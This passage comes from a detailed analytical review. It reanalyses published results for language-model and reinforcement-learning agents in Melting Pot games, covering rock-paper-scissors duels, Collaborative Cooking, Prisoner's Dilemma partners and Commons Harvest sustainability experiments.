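Such a player never loses on average, but it gains nothing from an opponent who always plays rock. If an agent in the population had such a habit, the others would learn to exploit it and the habit would disappear. The agents would then have little practice against predictable players.

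The PPO agents' standard errors are between 0.5 and 2.0. Twenty full-strength duels with random results would give about 5.3 over five episodes, which suggests that the agents weren't simply making strong, random choices. They probably fought few duels, collected very little before them or carried balanced inventories. An inventory with equal amounts of all three resources earns exactly zero in every duel, so it protects an agent just as well as random choices do. Cross and colleagues report only average rewards for PPO, so we don't know which of these habits its agents learned.

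The learners may also do worse because their weights are fixed during a test, which keeps them from adapting, but this can't be the whole reason, because the OPRE exploiter did well in the first five two-player scenarios. In the first of these, an agent meets a rock, paper or scissors bot chosen at random and needs to find out which one within the episode. The exploiter could do this only through its observations and memory, which the population-trained version of OPRE also has.

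Practice against exploitable bots seems to matter more, although it didn't help the actor-critic exploiter in the same scenarios. Leibo and colleagues also saw exploiters fail in an earlier version of the game. They point out that a beginner has trouble learning to win when it trains against strong bots, whereas agents in a population start out equally weak and improve together. Agents can therefore learn more easily in a population, but they may never meet the kind of predictable opponents they will face in the test.

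The narrow view is a weaker explanation. A window of five by five squares makes it hard to see what an opponent is collecting, but Hypothetical Minds has the same window and can infer the opponent's choice from its own reward. In Arena, the window is almost five times as large, and the learners still score near zero.

Reinforcement learning can produce agents that exploit predictable players in this kind of game. *Population-based Evaluation In Repeated Rock-paper-scissors As A Benchmark For Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* describes tests with 43 tournament programs, some deliberately weak. Several reinforcement-learning, online-learning and language-model methods learned good counter-strategies but lost to the strongest programs. None of Melting Pot's bots changes its rule because an opponent has worked it out, so a high score against them doesn't show that an agent could handle an opponent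 that does.

### Predicting rock and still not playing paper

Language models can fail against predictable opponents as well, even when they know what is coming. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Adapt to Other Agents In-Context?*, distinguish two abilities. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what another player will do. Functional theory of mind is the ability to act on this by choosing a good response. They measure the first by the share of correct predictions and the second by regret:

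regret per round = (best possible reward − reward earned) / number of rounds

In the first experiment, language models played 100 rounds of ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same choice. Judging by the scores, a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, so a perfect player would have a regret of 0 and a random player a regret of 1.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round |
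|---|---|---|
| Simple table-based learner | 97.4% | 0.08 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 |
| Falcon 40B | 96.2% | 0.97 |

Llama 2 70B predicted almost all of its opponent's moves correctly but played about as badly as a random player. If it had countered the moves it predicted, its regret would have been 0.05.

A model can predict its opponent's next move correctly and still respond badly. If it has read "rock" many times in a row, it can predict another "rock" by continuing the pattern, which its training prepared it to do. To play well, it must also work out that paper beats rock. Riemer and colleagues asked for the prediction and the move in separate prompts, so the model could choose a move without using its prediction.

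Including the prediction in the prompt for the move helped some models, but not enough. Riemer and colleagues also told Llama 3 70B the opponent's actual next move. Its regret was still 0.24, about three times that of the table-based learner, which had to learn the payoffs and the opponent's habit by playing. Adding an instruction to maximise reward lowered the regret to 0.15.

Removing the payoff table from that last prompt lowered regret further, to 0.10, but removing the history of earlier rounds raised it to 1.28, which is worse than random play. The model seems to have relied on which moves had worked before and struggled to reason from the payoffs.

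The models did even worse against an opponent that follows the same rule as Melting Pot's counter bot. Three models, each tested with six kinds of prompt, had regrets between 0.90 and 1.30, while the table-based learner had 0.21. Their predictions were also much less accurate here, so the models lacked both abilities.

Hypothetical Minds explicitly prompts the model to choose a counter to the opponent's predicted inventory. The Arena prompt includes worked examples, such as a paper inventory for opponents that play rock. ReAct has no such step between its reasoning and its list of movements.

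A failure to act on correct predictions could therefore explain why ReAct earns only 2.7 points from a bot that always plays paper. However, Cross and colleagues don't report how often ReAct or Reflexion predicted the opponent correctly, so the agents' low scores could also come from wrong predictions or slow play. Riemer and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, and newer reasoning models may be much better at turning a prediction into the right move.

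## Collaborative Cooking and Prisoner's Dilemma: a lead in one game, a deficit in the other

In Collaborative Cooking, Hypothetical Minds outscores PPO and OPRE with all three partners. Much of this lead comes from knowing the recipe, since simpler language-model agents mostly beat PPO and OPRE too. In Prisoner's Dilemma, Hypothetical Minds averages 40.8 points over ten scenarios, while OPRE averages 48.8. The deficit comes from four scenarios in which the best reply is always to defect.

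### Why the divided kitchen rewards specialising

The kitchen is nine squares wide and five high. The pots are in the barrier down the middle, where both cooks can reach them. Each soup needs three tomatoes but only one delivery, so a long walk to the tomatoes adds far more time than a long walk to the delivery point.

Suppose a short walk takes 1 unit of time and a long one takes 3, and ignore the time for dishes and cooking. A cook who is close to the tomatoes and works alone needs 3 × 1 + 3 = 6 units per soup. A cook who is close to the delivery point needs 3 × 3 + 1 = 10. In 30 units, they make 5 soups and 3 soups, or 8 in total. If the first cook only fills the pots and the second only serves, a soup takes 3 units, so they make 10 soups in the same time, and the server has time to spare.

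### From points to soups

Each soup is worth 20 points, and *Collaborative Cooking*, the documentation for an independent version of the game, specifies that every player receives them. An agent's score therefore includes points for soups delivered by either cook.

| Agent | Skilled partner | Semi-skilled partner | Partner that never moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical Minds | 628.3 ± 35.1 | 498.8 ± 78.2 | 426.8 ± 42.5 |
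| PlanReAct | 402.9 ± 70.1 | 455.6 ± 55.7 | 292.6 ± 36.7 |
| Reflexion | 292.6 ± 38.2 | 402.9 ± 65.0 | 398.1 ± 33.6 |
| ReAct | 225.4 ± 60.0 | 254.2 ± 39.1 | 383.7 ± 21.4 |
| PPO | 244.0 ± 76.1 | 86.0 ± 28.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| OPRE | 21.5 ± 15.0 | 36.6 ± 28.0 | 62.0 ± 62.0 |

Each soup is worth 20 points, so a score of 628.3 equals 31.4 soups, but the real number was probably lower. Cross and colleagues apparently scaled up the language-model agents' 12 scores by about 20% to match their standard episode length of 1,200 steps. An average over five episodes should be a multiple of 4, since the total must be a multiple of 20. None of the 12 scores is a multiple of 4, but they all become so, to within rounding, when divided by 1.199, the factor for scaling 1,000 steps to 1,199.

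PPO's scores correspond to 122 and 43 soups over ten episodes without any scaling. The next table removes the scaling factor from the language-model agents' scores and leaves the reinforcement learners' scores unchanged.

| Soups per episode | Skilled partner | Semi-skilled partner | Partner that never moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical Minds | 26.2 | 20.8 | 17.8 |
| PlanReAct | 16.8 | 19.0 | 12.2 |
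| Reflexion | 12.2 | 16.8 | 16.6 |
| ReAct | 9.4 | 10.6 | 16.0 |
| PPO | 12.2 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| OPRE | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.1 |

Even after this correction, Hypothetical Minds and its skilled partner deliver more than twice as many soups as PPO and the same kind of partner. With the semi-skilled partner, the ratio is almost five to one.

### Half a recipe

PPO's soup count falls from 12.2 to 4.3 to zero as its partner gets worse. Cross and colleagues attribute this to the specialised roles the agents had become used to in training. With an idle partner, an agent that has learned to fill the pots scores zero because nobody serves the soup, and so does one that has learned to serve, because nobody cooks.

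In training, such an agent would rarely have needed to do the other half of the recipe. When the pot was full, its partner was normally about to empty it, so the agent had little reason to fetch a dish itself. At test time, the agent has to fetch a dish when the pot is full, and it has no practice in doing so.

Agapiou and colleagues attribute OPRE's low cooking scores to a different cause, the lack of small training rewards for intermediate steps. Most earlier research on this kind of cooking game added such rewards, and Melting Pot supports them, but the researchers left them off so that they could treat all games alike. Without them, two beginners are very unlikely to complete a soup by chance. OPRE's 1.1 soups are therefore weak evidence about what the method could do with the usual training. Cross and colleagues mention that the extra rewards are off by default but don't report whether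 they used them for PPO.

### Why simpler agents do better with an idle partner

ReAct delivers 16.0 soups with a partner that never moves but only 9.4 with a skilled one. Reflexion also does worse with the skilled partner, dropping from 16.6 soups to 12.2. Yet a skilled partner should be an advantage, because every soup it delivers counts towards the agent's score.

With an idle partner, cooking is a fixed routine. The agent fetches three tomatoes, waits, serves the soup and starts again, and the pots change only when it acts or when a soup finishes cooking. A skilled partner changes the pots while the agent is walking. The agent may arrive with a tomato and find the pot full, a mistake Cross and colleagues often saw in the simpler agents. To avoid it, an agent has to recognise that its partner is handling the tomatoes and switch to dishes.

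Hypothetical Minds makes this kind of adjustment much better. It delivers 8.4 more soups per episode with the skilled partner than with the idle one, a gain of 47%. PlanReAct also delivers 38% more with the skilled partner, so part of the benefit may come from choosing an overall plan before choosing actions. The checking step in Hypothetical Minds may account for some of its lead over PlanReAct.

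The scores support a significant lead for Cross and colleagues' agent only with the skilled partner, where it beats PlanReAct by 225 points, nearly three times the standard error of 78. Cross and colleagues describe the agent as significantly better than the others with both active partners, but with the semi-skilled partner the lead is 43 points, less than half its standard error of 96. With the idle partner, the 29-point lead over Reflexion is also well within the noise.

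The comparison with reinforcement learning depends much less on the theory-of-mind module. With an idle partner, every language-model agent delivers at least 12 soups, while PPO delivers none and OPRE about 3. The language-model agents all have the recipe in their prompt and use the same path-finding code, which is enough to beat a reinforcement-learning agent that never learned the whole recipe. With a skilled partner, PPO delivers as many soups as Reflexion and more than ReAct.

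### Ten partners in Prisoner's Dilemma

The table gives average rewards, with standard errors for Hypothetical Minds. OPRE's standard errors are all about 1.

| Partner | Hypothetical Minds | Reflexion | ReAct | PlanReAct | PPO | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either a cooperator or a defector | 40.6 ± 12.9 | 44.5 | 57.9 | 37.0 | 20.7 | 67.2 |
| Cooperator | 78.7 ± 2.4 | 87.2 | 77.3 | 78.8 | 40.0 | 102.5 |
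| Defector | 21.9 ± 0.5 | 22.1 | 24.0 | 22.5 | 9.1 | 34.5 |
| Grim reciprocator | 31.6 ± 4.7 | 28.8 | 29.2 | 25.2 | 13.0 | 36.3 |
| Grim reciprocator, two strikes | 27.8 ± 1.2 | 29.3 | 30.7 | 28.0 | 16.5 | 38.1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 52.5 ± 1.1 | 33.9 | 35.8 | 42.2 | 15.4 | 37.4 |
| Noisy tit-for-tat | 46.7 ± 2.2 | 40.3 | 41.9 | 42.0 | 17.3 | 47.8 |
| Cooperates, then defects | 20.9 ± 0.5 | 25.1 | 28.4 | 24.9 | 8.8 | 38.3 |
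| Defector that turns to tit-for-tat | 42.1 ± 1.5 | 31.0 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 8.1 | 38.7 |
| Defector that turns to noisy tit-for-tat | 45.3 ± 1.8 | 34.7 | 36.6 | 40.6 | 15.1 | 46.7 |

Hypothetical Minds has the highest reward in two of the ten scenarios: tit-for-tat and the defector that turns to tit-for-tat. Cross and colleagues write that it leads in five, but this is true only among the language-model agents, which leaves out OPRE. PPO is last in every scenario.

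The average deficit of 8 points comes from the four scenarios in which the partner's behaviour doesn't depend on what the agent does. The partners in these scenarios are the cooperator, the defector, the mixture of the two, and the partner that cooperates for a while and then defects. Defecting throughout is the best reply to all of them. OPRE averages 60.6 in these scenarios and Hypothetical Minds 40.5. In the other six scenarios the partner responds to the agent's choices, and the averages are almost equal, at 41.0 for Hypothetical Minds and 40.8 for OPRE.

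Luck contributed to the gap in the mixed scenario. Based on its scores against each partner separately, Hypothetical Minds would average about 50 if it met cooperators half the time. It scored 40.6, so its five episodes probably included more defectors. ReAct's score of 57.9 suggests that it met more cooperators, so its lead over Hypothetical Minds there is weak evidence of which agent plays better.

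### Forgiving a tit-for-tat partner

An agent that defects whenever its tit-for-tat partner defects gets stuck in a cycle of retaliation. It can break the cycle by forgiving, which means cooperating even though the partner has just defected. The table compares retaliation and forgiveness after the agent defects once, using the rewards for inventories with five of the chosen resource and one of the other.

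| Duel | Agent that copies its partner | Reward | Agent that forgives | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects; partner cooperates | 4.03 | Defects; partner cooperates | 4.03 |
| 2 | Cooperates; partner defects | 0.69 | Cooperates; partner defects | 0.69 |
| 3 | Defects; partner cooperates | 4.03 | Cooperates; partner cooperates | 2.81 |
| 4 | Cooperates; partner defects | 0.69 | Cooperates; partner cooperates | 2.81 |

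The two agents differ only in duel 3, where the copying agent responds to the partner's defection by defecting and the forgiving agent cooperates again. The forgiving agent earns less in that duel but 2.81 in each later one, while the copying agent averages 2.36. Over 18 duels, the copying agent would earn about 42 points and the forgiving agent about 50. An agent that kept defecting after the first duel would earn only 29.

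Hypothetical Minds scored 52.5 points, equivalent to nearly 19 duels of mutual cooperation, so it probably cooperated almost throughout. PlanReAct scored 42.2, about what 18 alternating duels would produce, and Cross and colleagues report that such cycles were a problem for the simpler language-model agents. OPRE's score of 37.4 is consistent with its apparent tendency to defect nearly every time, and at that rate it would need around 34 duels to match Hypothetical Minds.

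Noise makes forgiveness more important because the partner sometimes defects without provocation, and an agent that retaliates each time starts a new cycle of defection. Hypothetical Minds still scores higher than the other language-model agents, but OPRE scores 1.1 points higher than Hypothetical Minds, a gap well within the standard error.

Oddly, OPRE earns 10 points more from the noisy partner than from the ordinary one, although the noise is supposed to add only defections. If OPRE nearly always defects, an ordinary tit-for-tat partner will defect in return, and random extra defections will change nothing. About four more duels in which OPRE defected and the partner cooperated would explain the difference. Perhaps the trained bot sometimes cooperates when it should retaliate, or some OPRE agents occasionally cooperate.

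### Punishing a defector until it cooperates

The two remaining partners switch to tit-for-tat only after being punished. An agent that keeps cooperating with them earns 0.69 per duel and never triggers the switch. Constant defection triggers it, but the agent doesn't benefit because its partner then copies every defection.

To profit, an agent has to punish and then stop. Cross and colleagues call this corrective punishment. Suppose that one defection is enough to trigger the switch:

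| Duel | Agent | Partner | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects | 0.69 |
| 2 | Defects, as punishment | Defects | 1.47 |
| 3 | Cooperates, as an offer | Defects, copying duel 2 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Cooperates, copying duel 3 | 2.81 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2.81 |

Duel 3 is the difficult one because the partner is already willing to cooperate but its next move is still a defection, so the agent can't see the change yet. Cooperating in duel 3 earns the agent 0.78 points less than defecting again, but it gains 1.34 points in every later duel, so the first of those duels more than makes up the loss. If the agent takes the partner's defection as proof that punishment has failed and goes back to defecting, it has to make the same offer of cooperation again later.

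Hypothetical Minds scores 42.1 with this partner, compared with 30 to 37 for the other language-model agents and 38.7 for OPRE. Its lead over OPRE is only about twice the standard error of that lead, so it is much less certain than the 15-point lead with tit-for-tat. When the partner turns to noisy tit-for-tat instead, OPRE leads by 1.4 points, which is effectively a tie.

### Partners that don't give a second chance

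The best strategy against a grim reciprocator, which never forgives a defection, is to cooperate throughout. Over 18 duels, this would earn about 51 points. Hypothetical Minds earns 31.6, so it can't have cooperated throughout in most of its episodes unless it fought very few duels.

Its standard error of 4.7 is also large for this game. One episode with a score of 50 and four with 27 would give the same average and almost the same standard error. That would mean the agent maintained cooperation in one episode and destroyed it in the other four, though other patterns are possible.

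The way Hypothetical Minds reasons may lead it into this trap. As long as the agent cooperates, a grim reciprocator behaves exactly like an unconditional cooperator, so the hypothesis "my partner always cooperates" predicts correctly and gains value. The agent then chooses a reply to the predicted inventory, and in a single duel the best reply to cooperation is to defect. The partner's retaliation would disprove the hypothesis, but too late for the agent to restore cooperation. Cross and colleagues tell the model to consider the long-term effects of its choices, which should discourage this mistake but evidently doesn't prevent every defection.

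With the two-strikes version, the agent could defect once without losing its partner's cooperation. Hypothetical Minds scores even lower here, at 27.8, which is below ReAct's score. Agapiou and colleagues advise against defecting even once, because the agent can't tell this partner from the stricter version without taking that risk.

Forgiving a defection can also lower an agent's score. Hypothetical Minds scores 20.9, the lowest of the four language-model agents, with the partner that cooperates at first and then defects for good. This is slightly less than it scores with the partner that defects from the start, probably because it keeps offering to cooperate after the switch, which loses it 0.78 points per duel. The same offers would restore cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner.

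### Faster collection or better choices?

Cross and colleagues suggest that OPRE leads overall because it collects resources more efficiently. They also point out that a fixed rule such as always defecting can earn high rewards without inferring anything about the partner.

Tests of an earlier version of their agent provide direct evidence of slow collection. In *Boosting Embodied Reasoning in LLMs in Multi-agent Mixed Incentive Environments*, Bhatia compared the agent's plans over 200 steps with the shortest plans that would have collected the same resources. The agent's plans took 26.5 steps on average, about twice the optimal 13.2. The agent passed over nearby resources and favoured those in the direction it was already facing. Once it had what it needed, it tended to wait in the middle of the map instead of looking for its partner. Bhatia adds that slow collection gives the partner a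 chance to start a duel before the agent is ready.

The defector scenario best separates the effect of speed from the effect of choice, because both agents should defect there. At 1.47 points per duel, OPRE's score corresponds to about 23 duels and Hypothetical Minds' to about 15. If Hypothetical Minds had also fought 23 duels, it would have had to cooperate in about two thirds of them to score so low. Bhatia found that the earlier version correctly predicted its partner's next choice 72% of the time across the ten scenarios, so that much cooperation is hard to believe, and speed is the better explanation for the gap.

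The cooperator scenario is less clear. OPRE's 102.5 points correspond to about 25 duels in which it defected and its partner cooperated. Hypothetical Minds' 78.7 points could come from about 20 duels of the same kind, which would mean it dueled more slowly than OPRE. They could also come from 28 duels of mutual cooperation, which would mean it dueled faster but earned less because it didn't exploit its partner. A mixture is also possible. Bhatia reports that GPT-4 almost always cooperates in the first duel, but cooperating with an unconditional cooperator earns only 1.22 points less than defecting, so it would take about 20 such choices to account for the 24-point gap.

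The speed explanation may be wrong, because the scores being compared may cover episodes of different lengths. Agapiou and colleagues plot the average reward per episode, and episodes of this game average about 2,000 steps. Cross and colleagues reuse those results but adjust their own agents' rewards for length, apparently to 1,200 steps. They don't mention adjusting OPRE's rewards. If they didn't adjust them, OPRE needed about 85 steps per duel with the defector and Hypothetical Minds about 80, so OPRE was no faster. At 1,200 steps, OPRE's average over the ten scenarios would then fall from 48.8 to about 29, below Hypothetical Minds' 40.8.

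Bhatia's results fit this possibility. In the report on the earlier version, which gives rewards per episode, the agent at least matches the ordinary learned baselines in every scenario. But it played only one episode per scenario, so chance or changes to the agent could also explain the different outcome. The published table does show a deficit, but that deficit is an uncertain measure of how well the agents play.

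### What the partner earns

A high score in Prisoner's Dilemma can come from cooperating or from exploiting a partner's cooperation. OPRE earns 102.5 points by exploiting the unconditional cooperator, and if it defected in all 25 duels, its partner earned only about 17. Defection is the best reply against this partner, so an agent loses points by cooperating.

In the same scenario, Hypothetical Minds' focal score of 78.7 could have come from defecting against its partner or from cooperating with it. The partner earned about 14 points if the agent defected in 20 duels, but 78.7 if both cooperated in 28 duels.

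The tit-for-tat scenario is more informative, because exploitation can't last. Hypothetical Minds' 52.5 points almost certainly reflect sustained cooperation, which would have earned its partner about the same amount. OPRE's partner probably earned about 34 points, slightly less than OPRE. Hypothetical Minds and its partner would then have earned about 105 points together, compared with about 72 for OPRE and its partner.

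With the unconditional defector, an agent's score depends on how quickly it stops trying to cooperate and how many duels it fights, so it doesn't show whether the agent can cooperate. With the grim reciprocators, neither agent comes close to what lasting cooperation would earn. With the stricter one, Hypothetical Minds averaged less than OPRE (31.6 versus 36.3) but may have cooperated more, because its average could include one fully cooperative episode, while OPRE's steady scores suggest that it defected early every time.

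The background players' return would settle most of these questions, but Cross and colleagues report only the focal agent's rewards.

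## Commons Harvest: results without a matching baseline

At least three groups have tested language models in Commons Harvest or a version of it, but none tested a reinforcement-learning agent trained for the same task. Mosquera and colleagues used a custom map and their own timing, and the other two groups changed the game's rules. These studies show how language-model agents behave when a group can destroy its own food supply, but they can't settle whether those agents beat reinforcement learning in Commons Harvest.

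### The agents of Mosquera and colleagues

Mosquera and colleagues based their agents on Generative Agents, a 2023 design in which language-model characters in a simulated world remember events, reflect on them and make plans. An agent's turn goes through up to three steps:

1. The model compares the latest observations with the current plan and decides whether the plan still fits.
2. If it doesn't, the model writes new goals and describes how the agent should behave in the long term.
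3. GPT-4 chooses the next instruction. Its prompt contains the plan, the goals, the ten latest reflections, the positions of known trees and the previous actions.

If the model infers that another player eats every apple it sees, the program stores this as text. Unlike Hypothetical Minds, which assigns values to its hypotheses, this design has no code that checks the inference against what that player does next.

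Every agent's planning prompt includes an instruction to make a plan that maximises the agent's own long-term wellbeing. An agent without an assigned personality is therefore self-interested rather than neutral, and has a reason to think ahead.

### Cooperative agents that wouldn't attack

In the first experiments, three agents shared a map of 18 by 24 squares with six apple trees. Mosquera and colleagues ran each of five conditions ten times. In three of them, agents had no personality, an instruction to be cooperative, or an instruction to be selfish. In the other two, the cooperative or selfish instruction came with a short description of what it meant in this game.

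The agents without a personality earned the highest average reward per agent, followed by the selfish agents and then the cooperative agents. Mosquera and colleagues report the rewards only in a chart.

The paper attributes the ranking mainly to attacks. A player hit by the beam leaves the game for five steps and returns at a random place. The beam is the only direct way to stop another player from stripping a tree, but the cooperative agents rarely used it, apparently because the models took cooperation to mean not attacking anyone.

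This explanation is plausible but incomplete. All three agents in a game had the same instructions, so none was assigned to over-harvest and be stopped by the others. Attacks may have helped simply because they took players off the map for a while, which gave the apples more time to regrow. The selfish agents with a description also attacked less and spent more time exploring than those without one, and Mosquera and colleagues can't explain why.

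They also measured how agents behaved near the last apple on a tree:

share = times an agent moved closer to the last apple / times the last apple was the nearest one

Eating this apple destroys the tree for the rest of the game, so a cooperative agent should have a low share, but the share was about the same in all five conditions. The instruction to cooperate made agents less willing to attack, which was their way of defending the apples, but no more careful with the trees.

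Mosquera and colleagues suggest that the selfish agents partly ignored their instruction and harvested sustainably. The similar shares don't support this, since they fit equally well with all the agents being careless. The measure is also imprecise, because it counts cases when the last apple was nearest but outside the agent's view.

### One tree, two bots and Pedro

A harder test put three agents in a small space with a single tree. The cooperative agents ate more slowly than the others and kept the tree alive slightly longer, but they didn't earn clearly more. No group harvested sustainably, and poor exploration can't explain this because the agents could always see the tree. A run cost $0.78 on average, compared with $8.57 for a six-tree run without personalities. If each round cost about the same, the one-tree games lasted about a tenth as long.

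Slower eating brought so little extra food because regrowth falls sharply when fewer apples are nearby. A tree with five empty squares produces 5 × 0.025 = 0.125 apples per step, or one every 8 steps, if each square has three apples nearby. If each has only one nearby, the tree produces 5 × 0.001 = 0.005 apples per step, or one every 200 steps. A group that eats slowly but still lets the tree fall to its last apples gains a short delay and hardly any extra food. To get much more food, it has to stop eating while several apples are left. The prompt included neither the regrowth rates nor this advice.

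In another test, two language-model agents played against the two greedy, attacking bots from an official Commons Harvest: Open scenario. The bots consistently earned more on average, mainly because they went straight for any apple in view while the agents spent more time exploring and repositioning. The bots' rewards also levelled off earlier, once trees had become scarce.

In half of the ten runs, at least one agent earned more than a bot. If all four players were equally good, this would happen more often, in about 83% of runs, because both bots would finish ahead of both agents in only one run out of six.

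The agents used the beam more selectively than the bots, which attacked almost five times as often and fired more when they saw no apples, even without a target. The agents' attacks were more than twice as effective. In the runs where an agent beat a bot, the agents found trees more easily and tended to attack players who were eating from the same tree.

Mosquera and colleagues write that the agents destroyed trees by taking the last apple more often than the bots did, but their chart caption says the opposite. They then credit the agents with some restraint, which makes sense only if the caption is right, so the error is probably in the text.

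The last test had three agents. One of them, Pedro, had instructions to be selfish, and all the agents knew from the start that he was. The other two aimed 86% of their attacks at him. Each had two possible targets, so random attacks would have targeted Pedro about half the time.

The language models could therefore use information about a harmful player, but they didn't have to discover it. Mosquera and colleagues write that the attacks on Pedro helped sustain the apples, but for this test they report only the attacks, not the rewards or the number of surviving trees.

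They propose adding a module that forms hypotheses about how the world and other players work, and turns a hypothesis into a rule once it has explained enough observations. Hypothetical Minds treats its hypotheses about opponents similarly, but Cross and colleagues didn't test it on Commons Harvest. The proposal also includes communication between agents, a shared set of rules, and reputation scores based on whether agents keep agreements.

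### Why these rewards don't fit beside the published scores

The test with bots comes closest to an official scenario, but it still differs in most of the ways that affect a score:

| | Official Open scenario | Test by Mosquera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents under test | 5 | 2 |
| Bots | 2 | 2 |
| Timing | All players move at every step | Bots make one move for every two by an agent |
| Published result | Learning curves | Chart of average reward |

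The number of players changes the score even if nobody plays better or worse. If a map yields 210 apples in an episode and the players share them equally, each player gets 30 apples in a group of seven and 52.5 in a group of four. Fewer players also harvest the trees less heavily, so the map may yield more apples in total.

In the official scenario, the five focal agents control most of the harvesting, and several of them can guard the patches. With two agents and two bots, half of the players are reckless from the start, but the slower bots have less time to do damage. Some of these changes lower the score and others raise it, and there is no formula to correct for them.

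The designers used reinforcement learning to train the bots as difficult co-players, not to score well as a group, so the bots' higher rewards don't establish that trained agents outperform language-model agents. The rewards do show that a greedy player can do well next to more hesitant ones. A reinforcement-learning baseline would need to replace the two language-model agents with agents trained to earn high scores on this map, with the same timing.

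### What trained learners earn when they share rewards

More recent scores for reinforcement-learning agents come from *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which rebuilds Commons Harvest and other games to run faster, with thousands of copies in parallel on a graphics processor. Its three versions of Commons Harvest keep Melting Pot's regrowth rates and have seven players, but the maps differ, and agents receive a grid of numbers instead of an image.

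Guo, Shi and colleagues trained PPO agents with different degrees of reward sharing. Each agent maximised

u = s · own reward + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · sum of the others' rewards

Here n is the number of players and s is the share of its own reward that an agent keeps. The results use the ratio of what an agent gains from another player's apple to what it gains from its own. With seven players and a ratio of 0.5, s is 0.25, so an agent keeps a quarter of the value of each of its apples and every other player receives an eighth.

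| Version | Own reward only | Ratio 0.25 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.75 | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |

In Open, agents that shared all rewards earned more than six times as much as self-interested ones. Across the three versions, self-interested groups left an average of one or two apples on the map, while fully sharing groups left about 18 to 24. This agrees with Agapiou and colleagues, whose reward-sharing learners did best in Open and Partnership.

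Guo, Shi and colleagues don't make clear whether the returns are team totals or averages per agent, though totals seem more likely. As a total, 67 would mean the seven agents averaged fewer than ten apples each, as a group might if it quickly stripped the map. As an average, it would mean the group ate about 470 apples, a lot for agents that leave almost nothing to regrow. If the returns are totals, the fully sharing agents averaged 60 apples each.

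A sharing ratio of 0.25 raises the return in Closed from 71 to 191 but hardly changes it in Open. Guo, Shi and colleagues explain that restraint is harder when the map isn't divided. In Open, a single self-interested player can ruin the harvest for everyone by taking the last apples of each patch, whereas in Closed it takes more than one, because a player that has emptied one room must first find its way into the other.

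They also tested agents that aim for a particular balance between their own reward and the average reward of the others. The balance is an angle:

angle = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

A target of 0° means all the reward goes to the agent itself, 45° means equal rewards, and 90° means everything goes to the others. The agent's penalty grows with the distance from its target. In Open, returns were 80 at 0°, 68 at 45° and 255 at 90°. The return was low at 45° because aiming for equal rewards doesn't protect the apples. If all seven players strip the map equally fast, their rewards are equal and none of them is penalized.

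These scores show how much reward agents can get through restraint, but they aren't Melting Pot scores, because the agents played with others from the same training run rather than with unfamiliar bots. In the main experiments, all seven agents shared a single network. There were also no language-model agents to compare them with. Guo, Shi and colleagues warn against comparing their results directly with those of Agapiou and colleagues, because the code behind the latter isn't public and the games present their observations differently.

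### Prompts about the future

In *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) tried to get language models to show restraint without training them. They used Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B in a text game they call Common Harvest.

The game has two regions instead of a map. At each step, an agent moves to a region, collects an apple worth 5 points, or waits. In the two-player version, each region holds up to five apples, and the chance that a new one grows there is

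chance of regrowth per step = apples left in the region / 5

With four apples left, the average wait for a new one is 1.25 steps, and with one left it is 5 steps. An empty region never recovers. Overharvesting slows regrowth much less here than in Melting Pot, where the wait rises from 40 to 1,000 steps. This environment also leaves out walking within a region, the narrow field of view and the beam.

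Even so, agents told to earn as much as possible soon emptied both regions. Nguyen and colleagues then added statements to the prompts from a psychological questionnaire that measures how much people consider the future consequences of their actions. Five of the statements describe long-term thinking, such as a willingness to sacrifice immediate wellbeing for later results. Agents given these statements waited or checked the other region when apples ran low, and they made the apples last longer. The seven statements that describe short-term thinking made agents even greedier.

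All the agents in these tests were given basic advice, partly meant to prevent uncoordinated actions with irreversible effects. In a separate comparison, this advice added 31 points (Llama) and 44 points (Qwen) to the group reward when the prompts also encouraged long-term thinking. For agents prompted just to earn as much as possible, it changed the reward by +8 (Llama) and −1 (Qwen). The models seem to have used the advice mainly when they were also prompted to consider later steps.

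Nguyen and colleagues could produce the same shift without changing the prompt. They compared the model's internal activity under long-term and short-term statements and extracted a direction c that separates the two. While the model was running, they added a multiple of this direction to its hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next:

new state = old state + α · c

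A larger α generally delayed depletion, but it didn't always raise the reward. With Llama, values above 0.1 made agents leave apples uneaten even when it was safe to take them. The time until depletion is a poor substitute for the reward in this game, because an agent that never eats would preserve the apples but score nothing.

In groups of nine, replacing self-interested agents with long-term thinkers raised the group's reward. The only baseline in the two-player game was a pair of agents that acted at random. The game might be easy for trained learners, since it has four actions and very few states, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't test any.

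Gallego's language models, which write policies as code, played Gathering and Cleanup, so their scores don't fill the gap in Commons Harvest either.

### Newer models with hidden rules

The studies by Mosquera, Nguyen and their colleagues used models that are now old. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, on OpenHarvest, a version of Commons Harvest in which agents have to discover some of the rules.

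OpenHarvest has six patches of apples in up to five colours. Each apple goes through three visible stages (unripe, ripe and overripe) and then rots. The stage at which a player eats an apple determines how many points it pays and how fast its square regrows, and both effects depend on the colour. For each colour, there are 3! = 6 ways to assign the three reward levels to the stages and another 6 ways to assign the regrowth levels, so five colours allow

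6¹⁰ = 60,466,176

possible sets of rules. Agents don't see these rules. An apple that rots grows back after a fixed delay whatever is around it, while an eaten one regrows only if other apples remain nearby.

Five copies of the same model play together for five trials of at most 400 steps each, all on the same map with the same hidden rules. The program records what each agent observes. Each agent also writes its own notes and condenses them into a short list of lessons after every trial. Agents can't talk to each other. Each model played three of these five-trial episodes, each with a different map and different rules.

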